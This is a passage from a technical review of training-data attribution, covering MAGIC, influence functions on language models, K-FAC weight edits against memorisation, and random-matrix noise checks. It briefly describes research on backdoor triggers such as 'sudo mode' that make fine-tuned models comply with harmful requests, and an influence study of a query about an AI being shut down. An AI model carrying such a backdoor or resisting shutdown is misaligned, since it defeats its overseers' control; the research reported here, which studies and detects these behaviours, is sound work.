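Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split an attribution method's error into a part that a better method could remove and a part due to the randomness of training. Retraining with the original model's seed fixes the initial weights and the batch order, which makes the second part zero. The result then shows how that particular model would have behaved with different data, rather than how an average retrained model would behave.

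MAGIC answers it by differentiating the output with respect to the weight of every training example, through the whole training run:

1. Train the model and store some of the intermediate states.
2. Calculate the gradient of the output with respect to the final state, which includes the weights and the optimiser's running averages.
3. Go back one training step. Calculate how much each example in that step's batch affected the output, and convert the gradient into one with respect to the previous state.
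4. Repeat step 3 until the start of training, and add up each example's contributions.

The result is the exact derivative for that run, up to rounding, and needs no inverse Hessian or damping. Subtracting the derivatives of the deleted examples from the original output predicts the output after deletion. This is still a first-order estimate, so it becomes less accurate as more data are removed.

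When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96 on a ResNet-9, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. On Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned to follow instructions, it reached 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance. Its predictions were also the right size, whereas those of TRAK and EK-FAC had to be rescaled. MAGIC's predictions became somewhat less accurate when they removed up to 20% of the data.

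The fixed seed favours MAGIC in this comparison. TRAK and EK-FAC are designed to predict the average response over many runs, but part of one network's response is specific to its seed. Their 0.25 therefore doesn't measure how well they predict the average. MAGIC's 0.96 applies to one run and doesn't guarantee that the same examples would matter with a different seed.

MAGIC also needs a separate backward pass through training for every query, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For one CIFAR-10 query it was 20 to 100 times faster than TRAK or EK-FAC, but a thousand queries would take as much compute as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs.

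The training procedure must also be smooth, meaning that small changes in the data weights cause only small changes in the derivative. Many standard procedures aren't smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred steps of ordinary training often make the rest of the run smooth enough, but MAGIC then can't attribute anything the model learned in those steps.

### How far back can a derivative reach?

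Two studies from 2026 examine when derivatives along a training run stop being reliable. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) removed an example from a single training step, replayed the rest of the run, and compared the measured change in loss with the predicted one. They found that using the wrong optimiser in the formula caused a large error. Earlier methods assume plain gradient descent, but most modern models are trained with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales the step for each weight. The table shows the rank correlations between predicted and measured changes in networks trained with AdamW.

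| Model and data | Learning rate | Formula for gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 10⁻⁵ | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.33 | 0.67 |

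The right formula helped in every case, but the learning rate mattered as much. Each step adds a small error because the formula treats the update as linear, and a higher learning rate makes that error larger. The errors accumulate over the remaining steps. On MNIST, Deng and colleagues found that predictions were almost perfect for examples near the end of training at every learning rate they tested, but worse for earlier examples.

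They didn't test MAGIC, which avoids the mismatch by differentiating the actual optimiser. MAGIC is still a first-order method, so it should become less accurate over long runs.

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues found this problem in *MathaMAGICal* (2026), when they applied MAGIC to language models learning arithmetic. They trained models with 86 million and 152 million weights from scratch on a mixture of web text and synthetic calculations. The test questions required an addition followed by a multiplication, a combination that never appeared in training.

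MAGIC failed numerically over the smaller model's full run of 30,518 steps. The gradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step backwards. At 0.5% per step, it would grow by a factor of about 10⁶⁶ over the full run, while the largest 32-bit floating-point number is about 3 × 10³⁸. As a result, 44.7% of the scores weren't finite numbers.

Limiting the size of the gradient during the backward pass made all the scores finite but no longer exact. Their LDS was 0.22 with one seed and 0.17 with another. Each test used only 12 subsets, so a single rank correlation of 0.2 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.4 to 0.7. The results rule out near-perfect accuracy, but they don't show whether the scores are useless or moderately good.

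The LDS was much higher for short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues trained the larger model for 100 more steps from each of four checkpoints, then retrained it 48 times from each checkpoint without a random 1% of the text blocks. The median LDS was 0.99 at three checkpoints and 0.86 at the one where the model was just starting to solve the test questions. In the smaller model, with 256 blocks per step, the LDS ranged from 0.57 to 0.94 for 100 steps but fell to 0.28 for 200 steps and −0.08 for 400.

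The accurate scores barely predicted those from another run. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, the correlations between rankings of the same blocks were between 0 and 0.08. If each score is the sum of a part shared by all runs and an independent part specific to one run, a correlation of 0.08 means the specific part has about 11 times the variance of the shared part. Averaging the scores of about 12 runs would then give a correlation of only 0.7 with the shared part. Averaging MAGIC's scores over seeds can recover the average effect of an example, as Ilyas and Engstrom say, but it could take many runs.

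Results for whole categories of data were more stable. Across runs, worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were consistently overrepresented among the blocks with the most extreme scores, both helpful and harmful. To measure their overall benefit, Lee and colleagues deleted one category at a time and retrained with three seeds. Without worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 test questions, compared with 148 after a random deletion of the same size. Without arithmetic facts, it solved 126. The effect of worked examples is large enough to distinguish easily from the noise between seeds, although part of it may come from their format, which matches that of the test questions.

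## What do curvature methods recover in language models?

Retraining a large language model many times takes too much compute, so researchers often judge curvature methods by checking whether the training examples with the highest influence scores look relevant, or whether removing some weight directions changes one ability and leaves others intact. Such results can show that a method detects a real signal. But the model might have behaved the same without an example that looks relevant, and only retraining can test that.

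### Influence scores on large models

Grosse and colleagues (2023) applied EK-FAC influence functions to large language models with up to 52 billion weights. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan recount in *Steering by Influence* (2026) that training examples about human survival strongly influenced a query about an AI being shut down, although they shared few words with it. Sindlinger and colleagues describe the same work as evidence that surface features drive influence scores more than meaning does. Both accounts can be right, because influential examples seem to become more abstract as models grow, as Sindlinger and colleagues also note.

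Noise alone would put unrelated text at the top of such a ranking, so a list of survival stories is evidence that the signal is real, but not that the model would have answered differently without those stories.

### Poor results after fine-tuning

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded that the answer is no. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral, two open models with about 7 billion weights each, using LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the frozen weights. They tested three gradient-based methods: plain gradient similarity, LiSSA, and DataInf, which saves time by averaging the inverses of single-example matrices instead of inverting their average. For comparison, they ranked examples by representation similarity, which compares the model's internal activations on two texts and uses no gradients.

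The methods had to find three kinds of training example:

- harmful examples, with 20 of them mixed into 20, 60 or 230 harmless ones
- examples of the same class as the query, such as the same emotion or the same type of arithmetic problem
- examples with the same backdoor trigger, a phrase such as "sudo mode" that makes the fine-tuned model comply with harmful requests

For Llama 2, the table gives the percentage of queries whose top-ranked example was of the right kind. The chance levels assume classes of equal size.

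| Task | Chance | Gradient similarity | LiSSA | DataInf | Representation similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful, 20 of 40 | 50 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| Harmful, 20 of 250 | 8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |
| Emotion, five classes | 20 | 26.7 | 27.2 | 33.2 | 88.5 |
| Grammar, ten classes | 10 | 14.0 | 15.0 | 39.0 | 100 |
| Arithmetic, ten classes | 10 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100 |
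| Backdoor, five triggers | – | 42.6 | 42.6 | 26.0 | 100 |

As a group, the harmful examples did cause the harmful behaviour. Attacks on Llama 2 succeeded 0.5% of the time after fine-tuning on harmless examples alone, and 90.5% after fine-tuning on a mixture of harmless and harmful examples. For the emotion and grammar tasks, Li and colleagues assumed that examples of the same class matter most. They did find that models fine-tuned on examples chosen by representation similarity performed better than those fine-tuned on examples chosen by influence.

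Noise in the Hessian can't explain these failures, because gradient similarity uses no Hessian and its results were almost identical to LiSSA's. An accuracy of 0.1% is also far worse than the 8% expected from a random ranking. One plausible cause is that a few harmless examples have very large gradients, which would give them high scores for almost every query.

Representation similarity wasn't perfect either. On Mistral, with 20 harmful examples among 250, it ranked a harmful example first for 96% of queries, but only 16% of the harmful examples were in its top 20.

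Li and colleagues propose three causes. The first is error in approximating the inverse Hessian. They argue that because the Hessian has low rank, even a little damping makes its inverse nearly a multiple of the identity matrix, so the curvature correction disappears. But low rank alone doesn't make the damped inverse uniform. With δ = 0.1, it scales gradients by 10 in a flat direction and by 0.099 in a direction with an eigenvalue of 10. Because the training gradients lie mainly in directions that aren't flat, the correction disappears only if δ is much larger than the eigenvalues in those directions. The close match between LiSSA and gradient similarity does show that the correction did little here, either because damping was high or because the solver stopped early.

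The second proposed cause is that fine-tuned models haven't clearly converged. The accuracy of the influence methods fluctuated during fine-tuning, while representation similarity stayed accurate.

The third is that the size of a change in weights needn't match the size of the change in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless or harmful data moved Llama 2's weights by the same distance, 0.13, but raised the success rate of attacks by 0.2 percentage points in one case and 90.7 in the other. This is weak evidence against influence functions, because an influence score multiplies the change in weights by the gradient of the output, so two changes of equal length can have very different scores.

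Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested influence scores by retraining. They used EK-FAC to rank fine-tuning examples by how much each should strengthen or weaken abstention, meaning declining to answer an unanswerable question. In four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they either deleted the top or bottom 2.5% of examples or doubled their weight. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and some went in the wrong direction. Every run used the same data order, so reshuffling can't explain the inconsistency, but Schioppa and colleagues showed that small differences can still grow during training.

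Luo and colleagues had much more success rewriting the responses in the same examples than deleting the examples. When they rewrote the responses to encourage or discourage abstention, the models' behaviour changed in the intended direction, and by more than when they rewrote random examples. The ranking therefore identified relevant examples, even though it couldn't reliably predict the effect of deleting them. Rewriting examples from either end of the ranking was effective, which suggests that the size of a score was more informative than its sign.

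### A controlled test in pretraining

Sindlinger and colleagues used retraining to check which examples a model's behaviour depended on before asking whether influence functions could find them:

1. Choose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and remove every training sentence in which a filter detects it.
2. Train one model on the full data and another on the filtered data, with the same initial weights but different data orders.
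3. Keep the test questions that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong.
4. Rank about five million training sentences by their influence on each of these questions, and count how many of the top ten have the property.

Each grammar question compares a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The ranking orders training sentences by the difference between their influence on the correct sentence and their influence on the incorrect one, which removes the effect of whatever the two have in common.

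The models used the GPT-2 architecture. Those trained on up to 1.3 billion tokens had 125 million weights, and those trained on more had 356 million. The next table gives results of the retraining check for the largest models, which were trained on 5.6 billion tokens of a general corpus or 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The fact questions cover only facts whose two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, appear together in at least ten training sentences.

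| Property | Correct example | Accuracy, full data | Accuracy, filtered data | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 | 103 |
| Negative polarity words | I'm not playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 | 1 |
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 | 1 |
| Question word order | Which girls ran? | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 | 49 |
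| Facts, general corpus | Warsaw, capital of Poland | 18.8% | 15.1% | 52 | 30 |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Warsaw, capital of Poland | 20.5% | 17.3% | 261 | 158 |

Sindlinger and colleagues trained with only one seed per setting, but the last two columns give a rough idea of the retraining noise. If two models were trained on the same data in different orders, we would expect about as many answers to change from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so perhaps 158 of the 261 facts lost on Wikipedia were lost by chance. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest another reason for the gains: removing sentences about Warsaw also makes the model less likely to give Warsaw as a wrong answer to questions about other capitals. Training a second model on the full data would help separate the two explanations. For negative polarity words and quantifiers, almost every change was a loss, so chance is a much less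 likely explanation.

Sindlinger and colleagues compared gradient similarity, K-FAC and TrackStar, which estimates curvature from the compressed gradients of the training sentences and queries. Their baseline was BM25, a text-search formula that ranks sentences by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. The table gives the percentage of the top ten sentences that had the property.

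| Property | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC | BM25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reflexives | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 | 100 |
| Negative polarity words | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 | below K-FAC |
| Quantifiers after "there" | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 | below K-FAC |
| Question word order | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 | similar to K-FAC |
| Facts, general corpus | lowest of the three | up to 35 | close to TrackStar | below TrackStar |
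| Facts, Wikipedia | lowest of the three | up to 26 | close to TrackStar | below TrackStar |

K-FAC did best on all four constructions, and TrackStar did best on facts. TrackStar was much weaker than gradient similarity on question word order, although Sindlinger and colleagues call gradient similarity consistently the weakest method.

These methods found the right sentences far more often than noise alone would. The filter for all the Wikipedia facts together removed only 1.2% of the corpus, so a random ranking would almost never find a sentence about one particular fact. A score of 26% is still low for a practical tool.

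The comparison with BM25 is less informative than it looks. The filter for reflexives searched for the reflexive words, as BM25 does, so BM25 was almost guaranteed a perfect score. For facts, BM25 was at a disadvantage because the difference between "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" leaves only the country names, so BM25's ranking did not favor sentences that also mention Paris. BM25 improved substantially when the ranking used only the correct sentence.

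The filters also limit the scores. In a manual check, the filter for question word order caught only 62% of the genuine examples, so a method that retrieved only genuine examples might score about 62%. K-FAC's 50% looks better compared with 62% than with 100%.

### Scale and surface similarity

The effect of filtering depended on how much text a model was trained on. This table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the training data lacked the construction.

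| Construction | 68M tokens | 130M | 1.3B | 5.6B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reflexives | +3.6 | −2.7 | −44.2 | −25.1 |
| Negative polarity words | −16.0 | −15.0 | −27.0 | −32.0 |
| Quantifiers after "there" | −23.2 | −9.6 | −4.7 | −6.8 |
| Question word order | −9.2 | −2.5 | −11.5 | −14.2 |

Influence functions were clearly better at finding reflexives in the models trained on less text, while their results for the other constructions changed only modestly with scale. But the retraining check gave no evidence that the 68-million-token model had learned anything from the reflexives. Removing them all raised its accuracy from 58.1% to 61.7%, as 276 answers went from right to wrong and 312 from wrong to right. The high scores influence functions got on this model therefore can't mean that they had found the source of an ability.

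Shared wording is a more likely explanation. Even in the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, 96% of the reflexive sentences that K-FAC retrieved contained the same reflexive as the question. Many of the other retrieved sentences were related to the reflexive construction but did not contain it, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for a question about "himself".

For facts, K-FAC often found sentences that mentioned only one of the two entities. On Wikipedia, this was true of 66% of the top ten sentences, while 19% mentioned both. About 22% were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to their rescaling of every gradient to length 1. The rescaling stops long gradients from dominating, but it introduces a systematic error by giving a single name a lot of weight in a very short text.

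On a sample of 500,000 sentences, EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction raised K-FAC's average score over the four constructions only from 55.9% to 56.1%, and the rank correlation between the two methods' influence scores was at least 0.97. Hong and colleagues found a much larger benefit, but they measured how well the scores predicted retraining, which is a more sensitive measure than the number of relevant sentences in the top ten. Sindlinger and colleagues also tried the query compression that Grosse and colleagues had used. On 16 queries per construction, its influence scores had a rank correlation of only 0.20 to 0.75 with those of the other versions, yet its share of relevant sentences was at most 6 percentage points below that of the best version. Different rankings can therefore do about equally well on this test, so it can't show which of them predicts retraining better.

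### Which layers to use

Researchers often save computation by calculating influence from only some of a model's layers. Yeh and colleagues (2022) recommended the first layer, which turns tokens into vectors. They argued that in other layers the gradients of different examples largely cancel out, so large influence scores there may correspond to almost no change in the weights.

Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, found that a layer's cancellation poorly predicts how well its influence scores identify harmful training examples. They added errors to the training data, fine-tuned four models on eight language tasks, and calculated influence separately for each group of layers. They then removed the 30% of examples with the lowest scores, which should be the most harmful, and retrained with ten seeds. The correlation between a layer's cancellation and the accuracy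 after retraining was between −0.3 and 0.3.

The best layers depended on the model. In Mistral 7B, early and middle attention layers worked best, and the worst layers gave accuracies 10% to 15% lower. In the smaller RoBERTa-Large, the last attention layers worked best. In Llama-3.2 1B, no combination of method and layer was better than removing examples at random.

The Llama ranking wasn't random, however. The mislabelled examples were concentrated at both ends, so the method rated many of them as very helpful. Noise could produce this pattern if it grows with the length of an example's gradient and mislabelled examples have longer gradients. Suppose every score is noise with mean zero and a standard deviation of 3 for mislabelled examples and 1 for correct ones. About 32% of the mislabelled examples would then score above 3 or below −3, compared with 0.3% of the correct ones. Their extreme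 scores would result from their longer gradients, and the signs would be arbitrary.

How scores are combined mattered as much as the choice of layer. The usual method adds up an example's scores over all layers and validation examples, so one extreme score can outweigh many moderate ones. Suppose example A scores −1 on each of three validation examples, and example B scores −10, 2 and 2. B has the lower total, although A scores lower on two of the three. Vitel and Chhabra instead have each layer and validation example vote for the training examples with the lowest scores. On Mistral, voting usually improved accuracy after retraining when the scores came from DataInf or from TracIn, a gradient-similarity method, but reduced it when they came from cosine similarity.

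Voting also changed the ranking of individual layers. With TracIn on Mistral, the final classification layer rose from 12th place to joint first. Its scores had contained useful information, but adding them up had hidden it. Vitel and Chhabra mainly tested the detection of bad fine-tuning data and didn't include K-FAC, so their results may not apply to tracing facts in pretraining data.

### Removing flat components of the weights

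Curvature can also guide direct changes to a model's weights. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used K-FAC to split weight matrices into components and removed those with the least curvature. Their main language model was OLMo-2 7B, whose training data are public. The method works as follows for a weight matrix W:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of text through the model. Record the inputs a to the layer and the gradients b with respect to its outputs.
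2. Average aaᵀ and bbᵀ over the tokens. Let vⱼ and μⱼ be the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the input matrix, and uᵢ and λᵢ those of the gradient matrix.
3. Write W as a sum of components cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, where cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.
4. Rank the components by λᵢμⱼ, which is K-FAC's estimate of the curvature along uᵢvⱼᵀ. Keep the highest-ranked ones until they account for 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero.

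For example, if the gradient matrix has eigenvalues 4 and 1 and the input matrix has eigenvalues 3 and 1, the four products are 12, 4, 3 and 1. The first is 60% of the total, so the method removes the other three components.

Removing flat components can suppress memorised text even though the loss on a memorised example typically curves sharply. Each memorised example has its own sharp directions, and these are much flatter when averaged over all the examples. If a direction has a curvature of 1,000 on one example in a million and none on the rest, its average curvature is only 0.001, compared with 1 for a direction that has a curvature of 1 on every example. Merullo and colleagues write that the sharp directions of individual examples "largely cancel in the average", but the curvatures in a Fisher matrix are never negative, so they are diluted rather than cancelled.

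The ranking also does not account for cᵢⱼ, the coefficient of each component in W. Near a minimum, removing one component raises the average loss by about ½cᵢⱼ²λᵢμⱼ, so removing a flatter component with a large coefficient can raise the loss more than removing a steeper one with a small coefficient.

### Memorisation, arithmetic and reasoning

Merullo and colleagues edited three of OLMo-2 7B's 32 layers. They compared the result with BalancedSubnet, a method that uses a set of memorised texts to learn which individual weights to remove. The table gives percentages, except for perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

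| Test | Original | K-FAC edit | BalancedSubnet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact recitation, training text | 99.9 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Exact recitation, historical quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 | 60.0 |
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| Trivia from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| Trivia with a source text | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
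| Logical deduction, seven objects | 32.8 | 30.4 | 36.0 |
| Perplexity | 19.0 | 22.8 | 23.6 |

The K-FAC edit damaged arithmetic much more than most reasoning. On one word problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original model but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The edit also damaged recall of facts about rare relations, such as who runs a company, more than recall of facts about common ones.

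General damage doesn't explain this pattern. BalancedSubnet raised perplexity slightly more than the K-FAC edit did, but it lowered the score on word problems by 6.5 points, compared with 22.8 for K-FAC. The apparent gains in reasoning are less certain. The gain on Boolean expressions is 12 of 250 questions, which could be due to chance, and the average over 27 varied tasks fell by 2.4 points.

It is also unclear how much the success in suppressing memorised text depends on curvature. Merullo and colleagues tried removing components with small singular values, which requires only the weights, and this worked almost exactly as well as the curvature method. It reduced recitation to 3.0% for training text and 17.5% for quotations, with a perplexity of 22.5.

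An experiment on an image classifier gives better evidence for using curvature. Merullo and colleagues trained the classifier with random labels on 10% of the images. The K-FAC edit and the singular-value edit both cut its recall of the false labels from 81.6% to 3.5%. The classifier then gave the true label for 66.5% of the falsely labeled images after the K-FAC edit, compared with 58.9% after the singular-value edit. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7% with K-FAC and to 67.8% with singular values.

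### Would a different sample change the edit?

Merullo and colleagues don't report repeating the edit with curvature estimated from different text. The spiked covariance model gives a rough estimate of the sampling noise. Each edited matrix in OLMo-2 7B has 4,096 inputs and 11,008 outputs, or about 45 million weights. K-FAC estimates only two smaller matrices, one 4,096 × 4,096 and the other 11,008 × 11,008. With 20 million independent tokens, γ is at most 0.0006, so true background eigenvalues of 1 would produce estimates between about 0.95 and 1.05.

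But tokens from the same passage aren't independent. If each 512-token passage counted as a single example, there would be about 39,000 examples, and background eigenvalues of 1 in the larger matrix could appear anywhere from 0.22 to 2.3. The true noise is probably between this estimate and the one that treats every token as independent.

Estimating the curvature of all 45 million weights without K-FAC would be much noisier, with γ above 2 even if every token were independent. K-FAC greatly reduces the sampling noise but introduces approximation error.

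Noise near the 60% cut-off could make the method keep one component instead of another. This should have little effect on the average loss if the two have similar curvatures and coefficients. It could still matter for a rare fact that depends on one of them.

### Why a successful edit doesn't give each component a meaning

The edit keeps the part of W that lies in the space spanned by the highest-ranked components, so the result depends only on that space. Suppose that part is 3C₁ + C₂, where C₁ and C₂ are perpendicular components of length 1. The directions (C₁ + C₂)/√2 and (C₁ − C₂)/√2, with coefficients 2.83 and 1.41, give the same matrix. Keeping or removing the whole space has the same effect on the model whichever pair one uses, so the experiment can't show that C₁ has a meaning of its own.

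Even an exact K-FAC matrix may not single out one component. A component's curvature is the product of two eigenvalues, so a component with eigenvalues 4 and 3 has the same curvature as one with eigenvalues 6 and 2. Every mixture of the two then has that curvature too, and K-FAC separates them only because it builds each eigenvector from a pair, one from each factor. Near-ties must be common among the 45 million products in each weight matrix, and a small error can mix their eigenvectors.

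The results therefore support the claim that removing the flat part of these matrices, which is a large group of directions, harms recitation and arithmetic more than it harms most reasoning. They don't show how the model uses those directions. Merullo and colleagues say that the flat part could contain memorised answers to arithmetic problems, or precise mechanisms for calculation that few training texts use. Either could explain the drop in arithmetic. To show that a single direction has a particular meaning, a researcher would have to change it alone and find an effect that doesn't also appear when changing mixtures of it and its neighbours.

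## How can a real direction or influence score be told from an artefact of noise?

The simplest check on a curvature result is to repeat the measurement on different examples. Random matrix theory makes this check more informative by relating the agreement between two noisy estimates to the accuracy of each. Most of the checks below come from statistical work on estimating covariance matrices or counting the meaningful dimensions of a dataset, and researchers have applied only some of them to neural networks.

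### Comparing two independent samples

Suppose a researcher keeps a network's weights fixed and computes the top Hessian eigenvector on two separate batches of equal size. Let q be the overlap of each estimate with the true eigenvector v. Apart from their signs, the two estimates are

u = √q v + √(1 − q) w and u′ = √q v + √(1 − q) w′,

where w and w′ are noise vectors of length 1, perpendicular to v. If the noise in the two batches is independent and favours no direction, w and w′ are almost perpendicular when there are a million weights. The dot product of u and u′ is then about q. The absolute cosine between the two estimates therefore gives the overlap of each with the true eigenvector, although the true eigenvector is unknown.

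Pacco and Ros (2023), in *Overlaps between eigenvectors of spiked, correlated random matrices*, derived the same rule for random matrices with one spike. The squared cosine between the two estimates equals the product of their overlaps with the true direction, so if the batches differ in size, the absolute cosine is the geometric mean of the two overlaps.

Their formula also covers noise that the two estimates share. If a fraction ρ of the noise variance is common to both, it simplifies in the spiked Wigner model to

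cosine = (ν² − s²)/(ν² − ρs²).

For ν = 2 and s = 1, the cosine between two estimates is 0.75 if their noise is independent, 0.86 if they share half of it and 1 if they share all of it. The true overlap is 0.75 in every case. Vigna and Bontemps compared estimates from nested sets of images, which share noise, so their cosines can't be converted directly into overlaps. If s is 1 for 256 images, the cosine between the 256-image and 512-image estimates would be 0.81 for separate sets and 0.93 for nested ones. *Eigenvector overlaps of sample covariance matrices with intersecting time periods* (2025) extends the theory to covariance matrices estimated from partly shared data.

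The rule also fails when two true eigenvalues are close together. *On the overlaps between eigenvectors of correlated random matrices* (Bun, Bouchaud and Potters, 2016) gives a more general formula for the average squared cosine, which multiplies each true eigenvector's overlaps with the two estimates and adds up the products. If each estimate has an overlap of 0.5 with v₁ and 0.5 with v₂, the sum is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The typical cosine is then about 0.71, although neither estimate has an overlap of more than 0.5 with any true eigenvector. Comparing the planes spanned by the top two eigenvectors avoids this mistake.

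A low cosine can also come from a real change in the eigenvectors. Bun and colleagues compared the correlations between 300 US stocks in 2004–2008 with those in 2008–2013. Sampling noise didn't fully explain the difference between the two periods' top eigenvectors, probably because the market itself had changed. The true eigenvectors can also change between two checkpoints of a network, so a test of sampling noise has to use the same weights for both batches.

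### Measuring curvature on held-out examples

Researchers can also use a second batch to correct the inflated curvature estimate for an eigenvector u found on the first. They compute uᵀH₂u, where H₂ is the Hessian of the second batch. This estimate of the curvature along u is unbiased because u was chosen without using the second batch.

For ν = 2 and s = 1, the first batch gives an eigenvalue of 2.5. The held-out curvature along u is only 1.5, because the squared cosine between u and a direction of curvature 2 is 0.75, and the remaining directions are flat. Dividing 1.5 by 0.75 recovers the true eigenvalue, 2.

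If the other directions aren't flat, their average curvature b has to be subtracted first:

ν ≈ b + (held-out curvature − b)/cosine.

In the earlier gradient-based example, with a background curvature of 1, a held-out curvature of 3.2 and an overlap of 0.12, this formula recovers the true spike of 20. Averaging the held-out curvature with the batch eigenvalue works in the spiked Wigner model, but here the batch eigenvalue is 125, so the average would be 64.

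*Debiasing Mini-Batch Quadratics for Applications in Deep Learning* found that, for a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, curvature along the top 100 GGN eigenvectors of a batch of 512 images was about ten times higher on that batch than on the full training set. The inflation came from eigenvectors that pointed in different directions on different batches. The eigenvalues were very similar from batch to batch, so comparing spectra wouldn't have revealed the problem.

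The same study tested the correction on an inverse K-FAC matrix used to estimate the uncertainty of a network's predictions. The correction takes the eigenvectors from one batch and measures the curvature along them on another. Before inverting, the study added a constant to every eigenvalue, as damping does. With small constants, the uncorrected single-batch version performed badly. The corrected version closely matched results from all 40,000 training images for constants from 10⁻⁴ to 10, even though its two batches together were no larger than the single one. Influence functions use the same kind of inverse, so the correction might help them too, but the study didn't test influence scores.

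Splitting the data makes the eigenvectors less accurate. Measuring curvature along a known direction takes fewer examples than finding the direction, so most of the data should go to finding it. In a simulation with 500 variables, Bun and colleagues found the eigenvectors with 1,000 observations and needed only 100 more for a fairly accurate held-out measurement.

The held-out curvature can also give a significance test. In *Estimating Graph Dimension with Cross-validated Eigenvalues*, Chen, Roch and colleagues (2021) split a graph's links into two sets, found eigenvectors with one set and tested them on the other. In a simulation with 128 true dimensions, only about the first 60 eigenvectors contained detectable signal. A plot of the ordinary eigenvalues showed no break there.

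For a Hessian, the held-out curvature along a direction u is an average over examples, so its standard error is easy to calculate. If the curvature averages 1.5 over 1,000 new examples with a standard deviation of 10, the standard error is 0.32 and the result is clearly above zero. If the background isn't flat, the result should be compared with the average curvature b instead of zero. A few examples with extreme curvature would make the standard error unreliable.

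A direction u can have positive held-out curvature without being a true eigenvector, because any mixture of two steep directions is also steep. The products uᵢᵀH₂uⱼ between different eigenvectors from the first batch can reveal such mixing. Suppose the held-out curvatures of u₁ and u₂ are 5 and 4.9, and u₁ᵀH₂u₂ is 0.1. Within the plane of u₁ and u₂, the second batch's top eigenvector would then be about 32 degrees away from u₁, so u₁ can't be reliably interpreted on its own.

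### A noise floor from the difference of two batches

Subtracting one batch Hessian from another cancels the true Hessian and leaves only noise. If the two estimates are H + E₁ and H + E₂, then

[(H + E₁) − (H + E₂)]/√2 = (E₁ − E₂)/√2.

The noise in a Hessian estimate can be isolated by subtracting the Hessians of two independent batches of equal size, which cancels the true Hessian. The variances of independent errors add, so dividing the difference by √2 restores the noise level of a single batch. The largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix estimates the upper edge of the noise, above which eigenvalues can be outliers. The Lanczos algorithm can find it from Hessian-vector products on the two batches.

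In the earlier example with true eigenvalues of 3 and 0.9 and s = 1, a batch gives eigenvalues of 3.33 and 2. The largest eigenvalue of the difference matrix is about 2, so only 3.33 is an outlier. The true eigenvalue of 0.9 stays hidden, because using a noise floor helps to reject spurious directions but doesn't reveal hidden ones.

Published uses of this floor for Hessians are hard to find. *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* (Hong, Sheng and Dobriban, 2020) describes a similar method for data matrices. The method randomly flips the signs of a matrix's entries, which scrambles the signal but leaves the noise about as large as before. A component counts as real if its singular value exceeds those of the flipped matrices. With 19 flipped matrices, the chance of finding a component in pure noise is at most 5%. The method also works when some entries are noisier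 than others. In one such example, an older method that shuffles entries found eleven components where there was only one.

Taking the difference of two batches applies the same idea to whole examples, because half of them get a minus sign. Redrawing the two halves gives many noise matrices from the same data. But the 5% guarantee assumes positive and negative errors are equally likely, which isn't true of matrices built from gradients.

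The floor can then be far too low. In the example with a million weights and 10,000 gradients, the noise eigenvalues of one batch lie between 81 and 121. The difference of two such batches, divided by √2, has a largest eigenvalue of about 85, so a researcher who used it as the floor would mistake about 95% of the 10,000 noise eigenvalues for outliers. Without the division by √2, the floor would be about 120, close to the true upper edge of 121. The undivided difference is therefore the better choice for a GGN estimated from far fewer examples than weights, though in the spiked Wigner model it would give a floor 41% too high.

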